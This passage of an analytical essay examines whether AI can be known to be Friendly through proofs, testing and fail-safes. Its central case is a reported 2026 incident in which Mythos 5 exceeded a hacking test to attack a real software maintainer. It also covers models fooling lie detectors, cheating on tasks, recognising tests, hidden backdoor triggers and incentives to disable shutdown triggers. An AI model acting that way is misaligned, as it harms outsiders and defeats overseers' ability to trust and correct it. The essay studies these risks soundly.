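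Machine-checked proofs are especially useful when an AI produced the result. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a second result, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm, because people could run it and see whether it recovered a key. If AI produces results far faster than people can check them, people will either fall behind or stop checking, unless each result comes with something a simple program can test.

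Undetected slips like the one in the OMS proof should therefore become rare, but errors like the one in Rabin's definition of an attack will not, because no checker tests for them. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to examine for themselves.

The machine may also prove something easier than what people wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

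Similar things could happen with the power grid. An AI that can't prove the controller safe against disturbances of 0.1 hertz might prove it safe against disturbances of 0.01 hertz, and describe this weaker result in the same words it would have used for the stronger one. Or it might add two assumptions that contradict each other, which would let it prove anything, including that the grid is safe. A proof checker would accept either proof, because both theorems are true.

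Training alone could push the AI in this direction, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a method in which one model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements while another tries to prove them, and the two learn together. A translation counts as correct if the second model can prove the translated statement and the statement is as useful for proving other things as the original was. Without the usefulness requirement, the translator would do best by making every statement trivial. Delgrange proposes having a language model revise the warehouse robot's specification when, for instance, something blocks a corridor, and rewarding the model when the verifier approves. That model can earn its reward either by finding a safer route or by writing a weaker definition of safety.

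Replacing old software raises the same question. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to replace existing programs with verified ones, reading each program's code to work out what it was supposed to do. If a payroll program has always underpaid people in leap years, the AI has to decide whether somebody intended that. If it wrongly decides that somebody did, the new program will also underpay them and will come with a proof that it is correct.

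One defence against all this is for people to read the formal statement and ignore the proof, which is usually far longer. Another is for a second AI to look for cases where two versions of a specification disagree, and ask people which answer they want. Ammann's programme is funding tools that reveal such cases and any hidden assumptions. These defences should work well for a sorting program, whose specification fits in two lines. They will be much harder to use for a system that deals with markets, weather and saboteurs, because the specification may be too long for any one person to understand, and the people who read it may need AI to explain it.

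### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The Safeguarded AI programme shows how funders see these difficulties. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The programme has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its director, Nora Ammann, contributed to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees in fields where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. The May 2026 plan drops much of this for two reasons. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so it moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to software tools for modelling and proof. It also judged that timely international agreement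 on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient.

The programme's first target is now cybersecurity. This is sensible because mathematical models fit computer systems better than any other part of the world, and AI is making software easier to attack. Ammann hopes to move on later to energy, transport and medical devices. Some of these systems would combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and the proof would cover all three together. Dalrymple and colleagues had recommended the same arrangement so that the backup could take over when events no longer matched the world model.

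The change also affects who benefits, because a hospital that installs verified software is harder to attack whatever anyone else does. A gatekeeper protects the public only if the developers of the most dangerous AI agree or are forced to use one. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has the same weakness, since chips that run only programs with safety proofs give little protection if another manufacturer sells chips without that restriction. ARIA has kept the part of the original plan that works without universal agreement, but that part would not settle whether a superintelligence is Friendly.

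Even the narrower programme relies on AI systems that have no safety proof of their own. It assumes that AI agents can do most of the work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme has not settled whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

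## Whether an AI can be known to be Friendly without a proof

Goertzel expected experiments with early systems to show how far people could trust an AI that seemed friendly but hadn't been proven to be, and people have been running such experiments for several years. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are language models. Developers adjust the numbers in a huge network until it predicts human writing well, then adjust them further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. They don't derive the model from a theory of good goals, and nobody has proved that its goals are good.

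An AI could be Friendly without a proof that it is. For any set of true axioms, some harmless programs can't be proved harmless, and a builder might also make a Friendly AI by luck. It is harder to say what could justify believing that a particular unproved system is Friendly. People trust new drugs without proof because of trials, but an AI, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

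### Random minds

The oldest reason for distrusting an unproved AI is a counting argument. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked readers to consider every mind that a trillion bits can describe, which allows 2^1,000,000,000,000 descriptions. If hardly any of these minds care about people, then an AI that nobody has proved Friendly probably isn't Friendly. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made a version of this argument to Goertzel, saying that a mind picked at random has effectively no chance of being Friendly.

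In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel replied that "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society. The share of all possible programs that would be friendly may be tiny, but so is the share that play good chess. Most random programs crash or loop forever, yet programmers still write good chess programs. Yao's claim that safe policies have measure zero has the same weakness, because developers don't choose policies at random.

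In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Selection among random mutations is not random, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96 per cent similar, so evolution could get from one to the other in small steps. Gyges argues that developers also move in small steps from systems they already have, towards targets that come mostly from human writing. The real equivalent of a random mind is an untrained network, which produces only noise.

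A 2026 version of this reply argues that training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and they mostly vary methods that already work. They will therefore explore only a small fraction of the possible designs, and the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. This makes most of Yudkowsky's trillion-bit minds irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the descendant will be good.

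These replies defeat the argument from random minds. Gyges also claims that counting is the core of MIRI's whole case, which is less convincing, because evolution gives another reason for concern. It shows that a process can select very effectively for one thing and produce minds that want another. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but most people don't want as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

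### What training selects for

Kaj Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* answers Goertzel. It assumes that people build and raise an AI as Goertzel proposed, and argues that the AI would still very probably be unfriendly. The argument does not appeal to random minds. Many different sets of concepts fit the same human behaviour, so an AI that learns from our behaviour might acquire a concept that agrees with ours in every case so far but disagrees in the next one. People would have trouble noticing, because they would likewise have to infer the AI's concepts from its behaviour.

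The same difficulty applies to goals. Suppose human graders score an assistant's answers. An assistant that wants to help, one that wants high scores, and one that wants only to finish each task would all give the same answers to easy questions, so training on those questions can't distinguish between them.

Even if most of the goals that fit the training are bad, their number is a poor guide to the chance of getting one. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using 1,000 labelled photographs, and then has to label 1,000 new ones. There are 2^1000 ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with the old labels, and nearly all of them get about half the answers wrong. Yet trained networks label most new photographs correctly, because training favours some patterns over others.

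The worry about goals has better support than this. Graders sometimes mistakenly reward an answer that only looks good, and in those cases training favours an assistant whose goal is high scores over one whose goal is to help. A chatbot that invents convincing quotations from a document it can't read may have learned to do so from graders who didn't check.

Sotala's draft predicted that an AI would probably mislearn human concepts, but language models have learned from text to discuss kindness, fairness and harm about as sensibly as most people. The draft also assumed that an AI's understanding of what we wanted doesn't matter if it doesn't guide the AI's actions, and this premise looks much stronger after the events of 2026.

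### The case that models are turning out well

Some researchers think developers are already succeeding. They point out that language models are mostly kind and honest unless someone works hard to make them otherwise, and that more capable models have become better at following their developers' intentions. In 2023 the research group Apollo had a model trade shares for a simulated firm, under human managers, and gave it an insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and lied about it, but clear instructions against this brought the rate close to zero. The optimists think the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. They conclude that models learn what is good from human writing, that later training strengthens this, and that each well-behaved model can help people train the next.

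Several of these findings came with less encouraging results. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, whose work the optimists cite, trained models against an automatic lie detector. In some settings this cut the rate of lies from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, but in others the models learned to fool the detector and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Also in 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.5 impossible programming tasks and asked it to say so if a task couldn't be done. It still cheated on 35 per cent of them. Such cheating is bad, but much less serious than plotting against humanity.

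A developer's fullest argument from such evidence is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One of its claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe bad tendencies that show up across most situations and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly
- a review of how it trained the current models
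- its tests of how those models behave

Taken alone, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic takes them together to support "very unlikely".

Combining modest evidence like this is reasonable if the checks would fail for different reasons. If each of four independent checks would miss a bad model one time in four, all four would miss it only one time in 256. But if a model that could fool one check could fool them all, the figure would still be one in four. The report lists some possible shared causes of failure among its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

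The final ratings are also rough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary of the alignment risk posed by its new model, Claude Mythos 5, changing "low" to "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). The August report raised the rating for high-stakes settings to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted "low" for the November model as well, but described such judgements as "a function of vibes".

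Outsiders have had limited means of checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

### The incident of July 2026

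On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving their systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had been testing how well models could hack. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and some safeguards were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

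During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. If that was an honest mistake, the incident would reveal little about the model's goals. AISI (2026) examined whether it was in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

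Järviniemi and colleagues took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from there in a simulated copy of the internet, and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it was left to continue in the simulation, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

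So the model could give the right answer about harm without acting on it, as Sotala's premise allows. Five of the six other models also attacked often in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in just three of the seven.

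Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly bad reasoning in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though many human programmers use such files. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had simply been confused, some of their errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task.

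Anthropic (2026) reached a similar view in September about four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 again insisted that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The company had first blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test set-ups, and now regretted inferring what the model believed from what it said.

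Some of Anthropic's findings are reassuring. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training for signs of internet access, and found no further cases of comparable severity. In the incidents it studied, the models were reckless in pursuing what people had asked for, but Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to escape oversight. Even so, Mythos 5 was not reliably good for people, as a Friendly AI has to be.

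The incident is also evidence about testing. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Järviniemi and colleagues later put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given for holding back |
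|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher. Even so, two models that looked alike in Anthropic's tests looked very different here. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found no signs of problems this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

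This also complicates the argument about the small corner of possible designs. Anthropic's models in the table were all made by the same general method, yet their rates range from 0 to 60 per cent.

### When the model recognises the test

In Anthropic's re-creation of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. This might mean that Anthropic's training improved. The company has some evidence for this, because it found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that it had kept out of training.

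The newer models may also have become better at noticing tests. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the models noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

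Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model has good goals if a model with bad goals could recognise the test and behave well. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has bad goals, and that such a model would fail a certain test 90 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But if a bad model would recognise the test half the time, and behave well whenever it did, a pass reduces the chance only to about 6 per cent. If a bad model would always recognise the test, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many tests of the same kind the model passes.

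AI models seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic's investigators look inside its models for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts they audited for Mythos 5.2, the November model, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. That estimate matters because a model that notices a test but behaves exactly as it would have anyway is no cause for concern.

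Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of AISI's runs that the responses it was getting were fake, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made the same excuse when the people were real.

### Systems far beyond the ones tested

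All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still switch off and examine. Good results from these systems are weak evidence about stronger ones, but bad results carry over quite well, in that they show the training method doesn't reliably produce good behaviour.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in AISI's exercises, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back. A more capable model with the same tendencies would overcome more of those obstacles. OpenAI's next two models in the table attempted an attack in 7 per cent and then 32 per cent of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the rise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported Astra's higher rate in September. Anthropic's models show the opposite trend after Mythos 5, so greater ability doesn't always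 lead to worse behaviour. But we can't tell from a low score alone whether a model showed restraint or lacked ability.

Gyges thinks the solution is to take small steps. If each model differs only slightly from the last and people study each one carefully, things go badly wrong only if researchers greatly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand the models they already have. This policy is sensible, but Anthropic made a misjudgement of this kind between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The company noticed because the model visibly did something people could recognise as wrong. With a superintelligence, people might not recognise the harm, just as Conitzer's ants could not have evaluated medical research.

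It is especially hard to test whether an AI would seize power if it could. People would have to give it a real opportunity, which is far too dangerous, or a fake one, which a sufficiently capable AI might recognise as fake. Good behaviour in every other situation does not settle what the AI would do in this one.

The present evidence still has some value. If trained models had strange goals with no connection to what people asked for, Yudkowsky's pessimism would look much better founded. Instead, they mostly fail by being careless or dishonest while doing an assigned job. That should somewhat raise anyone's estimate of the chance that training can produce a Friendly AI, but it is far from enough to know that a given superintelligence is Friendly.

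### Between testing and proof

A theorem that depends on an unproved conjecture can still justify a lot of confidence. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it up to four quintillion. If somebody proved that an AI is safe provided Goldbach's conjecture is true, it would be odd to refuse to run the AI because the conjecture is unproved. Such a theorem is useful whenever people have better reasons to believe the conjecture than they had to believe that the AI was safe.

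The conjecture needs more support than a long run of successes. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and it is slightly too high for every large number that anyone has checked. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low for infinitely many numbers, the first of which is probably near 10^316. An AI that behaves well in every test could likewise fail in a case that nobody tested. People trust Goldbach's conjecture partly because a large even number can be split into two parts in so many ways that it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them gave two primes.

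The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has a research programme on reasoning of this kind. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A *heuristic argument* starts with an estimate that treats quantities as unrelated, then corrects that estimate each time someone finds a connection between them.

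Pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If a number being prime had no bearing on whether the number two higher is prime, there would be about 6,250 such pairs below a million. But if the first number is odd, so is the second, which rules out the most common reason for not being prime. Correcting for this and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true number of 8,169. This argument is not a proof, and a further connection could always change the estimate, but unlike counting examples, it explains why there are about that many pairs.

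ARC hopes to reason about neural networks in the same way. A method that tracked the statistics of a network's activity from layer to layer might estimate even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophic output, which is too small to measure with any feasible number of tests. It might also explain why a network behaves well on ordinary inputs, so that people could notice when it behaved well for a different reason, such as having recognised a test.

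The methods are still far from doing this for leading language models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated the chances of rare outputs from small language models with at most four layers. Their best methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, and did better than methods based on the network's internal statistics. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, as a challenge to explain them fully. Each has fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers, while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more. ARC had made only partial progress on explaining one with 432.

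Finding such an explanation may also be infeasible for some networks. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can hide a trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing will find. For some simple kinds of network, even inspecting every parameter doesn't help. Nothing in ordinary training favors hiding a trigger this carefully, so ARC's approach might still work for the networks developers produce today. But an AI that trained its own successor could deliberately hide a trigger in it.

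## Whether fail-safes can work if the AI is not Friendly

If neither proof nor testing can show that an AI is Friendly, its builders might still run it with fail-safes, which are mechanisms meant to limit the damage if its goals are wrong. A fail-safe can be a rule in the AI's program, such as an instruction to stop when certain people tell it to. It can also be outside the program, such as a sealed computer, a person who must approve each action, or a monitor that halts the machine when something looks suspicious. A lift has a similar safeguard in the brakes that grip the rails if it drops too fast, whatever the cause. Unlike a lift, however, an unfriendly superintelligence might try to defeat its fail-safes.

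### The argument that fail-safes depend on Friendliness

Many people who worked on Friendly AI concluded that fail-safes cannot replace it. They spread their argument over several exchanges, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI whose goals conflict with a fail-safe has a reason to get past it.
2. If the AI is far more capable than the people who designed the fail-safe, it will find a gap that they missed.
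3. If the fail-safe is part of the AI's own program, it will survive self-modification only if the AI's goals favour keeping it.
4. So a fail-safe lasts only if the AI has goals that support it, and giving an AI such goals is part of the problem of Friendliness.

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox (then a research associate of the Singularity Institute), states the claim about gaps bluntly: "simple constraints on behavior have no value" against AIs that are smarter than humans and choose to bypass them. But greater ability doesn't always win. Anyone who has learned the technique can checkmate the best chess program in the world with a king and queen against its lone king. Whether a superintelligence could escape its restraints depends partly on how strong a position people start from and whether they keep it. Theorems about undecidability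 don't settle this, since they rule out a perfect judge of all programs but don't show whether a restraint on one particular machine would work.

In January 2013, in the discussion under Joshua Fox and Sotala's post on the institute's plan, Yudkowsky considered a trigger that suspends the AI when some warning sign appears. He argued that the trigger would survive the AI's rewriting of its own code only if the AI judged that being suspended and examined in those circumstances was better than carrying on. He called this a hard open problem in Friendly AI.

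It is hard to design a suspension trigger that an AI has no reason to remove or set off. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if the trigger suspends it. It will do better by its own standard if it leaves the trigger out of its next version. The designers could try to remove this motive by crediting it with 100 units whenever the trigger goes off. But if they credit it with only 99, it still has a reason to avoid suspension, and if they credit it with 101, it has a reason to set the trigger off. Even at exactly 100, the AI has no reason to copy the trigger into a successor, so it might drop the trigger to save a little effort. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI studied schemes of this kind in 2015 and found none that met all their requirements.

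A fail-safe outside the AI's program, such as a power switch in another building, doesn't have to survive rewrites of the code, so its reliability depends only on its design and its operator's judgement.

The argument's conclusion also needs qualifying, because a fail-safe requires only some of what Friendliness requires. Ann, Ben and Cai can't agree on what to do with their valley, but they could easily agree that the AI should stop when all three tell it to. Like Friendliness, a lasting shutdown rule needs a goal that survives self-modification, but its specification can be much simpler. If Friendly AI is impossible because nobody can define what is good for people, a shutdown rule might still be possible. But if it is impossible because no goal survives a long series of rewrites, any shutdown rule that depends on the AI's goals will fail too.

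### Security without goals

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, thought people should work on computer security instead of discussing the goals of AI. If people could protect everything they own as well as they protect encrypted messages, an AI's intelligence and goals would hardly matter. A common kind of cipher has 2^128 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. Intelligence helps only if it reveals a shortcut, and Szabo's argument assumes there is none.

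*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Wei Dai, 2012) explained why Dai disagreed despite having a very similar background. Dai had written Crypto++, a widely used encryption library, partly in the hope that better security would protect people from future machines. Two considerations changed Dai's mind. One was that attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Even programs written for security, such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL, had contained flaws that exposed the computers running them.

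Dai's other reason was that complete security can't be defined without considering goals. Suppose someone lives in an impregnable fortress, and an AI talks them into adopting its goals with an argument that is extremely convincing but wrong. Nobody has broken in, but it is hard to call that person secure. Defining what it means for an AI to subvert a person or another machine requires saying what that person or machine was trying to do. Dai concluded that solving security in full generality is essentially the same problem as solving Friendliness.

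Attackers have the advantage with present software, but that could change. ARIA's programme is in effect a bet that machine-written proofs will change it. The HAWK attack suggests they may not, since an AI found a shortcut that two years of expert review had missed. Dai's point about goals is more lasting, but it applies only to complete security. People don't have to decide what counts as a fair argument before trying to confine an AI to its own computer. Confining it would protect them from some disasters but not from bad advice.

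Szabo answered that law, along with computer security, was the most important thing to study, because millions of people had developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it on agents with very different values. A commenter replied that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong, so civilian control of the army would be a closer comparison. Rich countries have become better at this, but the commenter credited changes in ideology and technology more than law. Yampolskiy and Fox likewise doubted that law would bind a superintelligence, which could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people offered for good behaviour. Law looks more promising for AIs of roughly human ability, which could still gain from cooperating.

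### What an alarm can do

Yudkowsky granted fail-safes one role, which is to reveal that the main approach has failed while people can still abandon it. He described two possible alarms. One is a trigger in the code that fires when the AI starts looking for a way to deceive its programmers. The other is a person who watches for signs of trouble that nobody yet knows how to describe in code.

An alarm can do this job without being very reliable. If it goes off only 30 per cent of the time when an AI misbehaves, and the AI misbehaves ten times, the alarm has a 97 per cent chance of going off at least once. This assumes that the AI doesn't get better at avoiding notice. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than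 the researchers had expected.

What people do after an alarm matters as much as whether it goes off. Yudkowsky thought it was fatal to plan on detecting a problem, correcting it and announcing that the AI was back on track, however good the odds might look to the people who proposed it. He didn't work out an example, but suppose that one design in ten is sound, and that the alarm goes off for 90 per cent of faulty designs and never for sound ones. A team that abandons the project at the first alarm has a 9 per cent chance of ending up with a faulty AI. A team that keeps trying new designs until the alarm stays silent has a 47 per cent chance, because each faulty design it tries is another chance for the alarm to miss a fault.

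A team that learns from each alarm should do better than this, because its later designs are more likely to be sound. But it may do worse if it mainly learns how to keep the alarm from going off.

### Forty per cent of forty per cent

Joshua Fox and Sotala wanted fail-safes to do more than sound a warning. They preferred a 40 per cent chance of 40 per cent safety (0.16) to a 10 per cent chance of complete safety (0.10), but they thought people could develop fail-safes and the theory of Friendliness in parallel. If the two efforts are independent and don't compete for staff or money, the chance that at least one works is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24 per cent.

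They also expected to need fail-safes whether or not the theory succeeded. Teams willing to use untidy methods would probably build AGI before teams that insisted on a proof, so a perfect design might arrive too late. Any real program also departs from its theory, so even a proved design would need the same protection as an unproved one. They gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that researchers have implemented only as scaled-down toy systems. A reply from the institute's side accepted that several layers of technical and social safety would be necessary.

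Yudkowsky called the 40 per cent an illusion based on experience as well as his argument about accumulating risks. He said he had seen many proposals that seemed to their inventors to have a 40 per cent chance of working, but that he knew had none. He advised people to pick a small part of the problem and solve it in a way that lets them know they have solved it.

His answer changes the result only if the rough method is much worse than Fox and Sotala supposed. If the chance of finding the method is 40 per cent, the two options are equal when it works 25 per cent of the time. If it works only 10 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.04 and the theory is the better bet. All of these figures are illustrative, and nobody in the exchange had measured anything. Yudkowsky's experience of bad proposals is some evidence that outsiders overrate such proposals, but it can't show that every future one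 will be as bad.

The underlying disagreement was about how quickly the first AGI would improve itself. Fox and Sotala conceded that if an immediate, explosive improvement were almost certain, the theory might be the only hope, however unlikely it was to succeed. But they doubted that anyone could be so sure, and suggested that an intuitive estimate of 99 per cent should usually be about 70. A commenter who defended the post imagined a slower transition, in which fail-safes hold back powerful AIs that are not yet superintelligent while other people finish a design that can be trusted at any level. Yampolskiy and Fox likewise saw confinement as a stopgap that might be useful until superhuman intelligence arrives.

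Events up to late 2026 fit this slower course of development better than an immediate intelligence explosion. AI systems have become very capable while people can still switch them off and study them. That makes temporary fail-safes more valuable than Yudkowsky allowed, though it doesn't show that they will keep working after this period ends.

### Layers that fail together

Perhaps several weak fail-safes add up to a strong one. Suppose that three defences each miss 10 per cent of dangerous failures. As with Anthropic's four grounds for trusting its models, the result depends on whether the defences miss the same failures:

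| How the defences fail | Failures that get past all three |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.1% |
| One shared cause defeats all three in 1% of cases, and otherwise they fail independently | About 1.1% |
| Always in the same cases | 10% |

Even a rare shared cause of failure makes the chance that every layer fails about eleven times higher than it would be if the layers were fully independent. Adding more layers of the same sort hardly helps, because the shared cause defeats those too, so the chance can't fall below 1 per cent.

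The protection that several layers give together depends on how often each fails when the previous ones have already failed. Suppose the first defence misses 10 per cent of failures, the second misses half of what reaches it, and the third misses 80 per cent of what is left. Then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4 per cent, get through all three. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this method to humanity's survival. They list four ways in which humanity might survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy it, people ban the dangerous research, powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any that have such a goal. They estimate the chance of each assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

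Commenters on Fox and Sotala's post disagreed about which row of the table describes a superintelligence. One argued that an AI is always less likely to beat two defences than to beat either alone, unless the failures are perfectly correlated or the defences weaken each other. Another replied that perfect correlation was virtually certain, because a mind far beyond ours would find a single weakness that no human had thought of. The first commenter objected that this ascribed magical powers to the AI.

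Neither was clearly right, but the sceptic had identified the most likely shared cause of failure, the AI's own ability. A defence may stop 90 per cent of accidents because accidents happen more or less at random. If a tenth of a fence is missing, a sheep that wanders up to it will probably miss the gap, but a burglar will look for it. Against a capable opponent, the 10 per cent failure rate may therefore be too low for every layer at once, and the chance that all three fail together could even be higher than 10 per cent. Layers might fail together with a more capable model even if they fail independently with today's models.

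Some of the methods that developers already use to train models might fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checks seven such methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or an early tendency to deceive. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into present training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker AI to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and that six of the seven methods might fail if the model behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations.

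Other combinations look better. One pairs a method in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge with a method that adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai found only one condition in their list to which both are vulnerable, but whether the two would work together in practice is still an open question. The assessment rests entirely on theoretical judgement, which Dung and Mai describe as highly exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished system. It therefore provides little direct evidence about shutdown rules or confinement, but it does show that a large set of methods may include few independent ones.

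Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails for different reasons. Suppose a developer has one defence that misses 10 per cent of failures. Adding a second defence of similar quality that misses 80 per cent of the same cases reduces the share missed by both only to 8 per cent. Adding a cruder defence that misses 40 per cent of all failures, but independently of the first, reduces it to 4 per cent.

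Fail-safes may also improve the odds without making them acceptable. One reader took Yudkowsky's view to be that any combination of defences around a self-improving AI with the wrong goals would still leave too much risk to justify building it. If three layers of defence reduced the chance of disaster from 99 per cent to 80, they would be worth adding to an AI that somebody was going to run anyway, but they would be a poor reason to run it.

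### Tools without goals

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an AI designed to be Friendly would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if its builders had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked it, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI's at more than 90 per cent.

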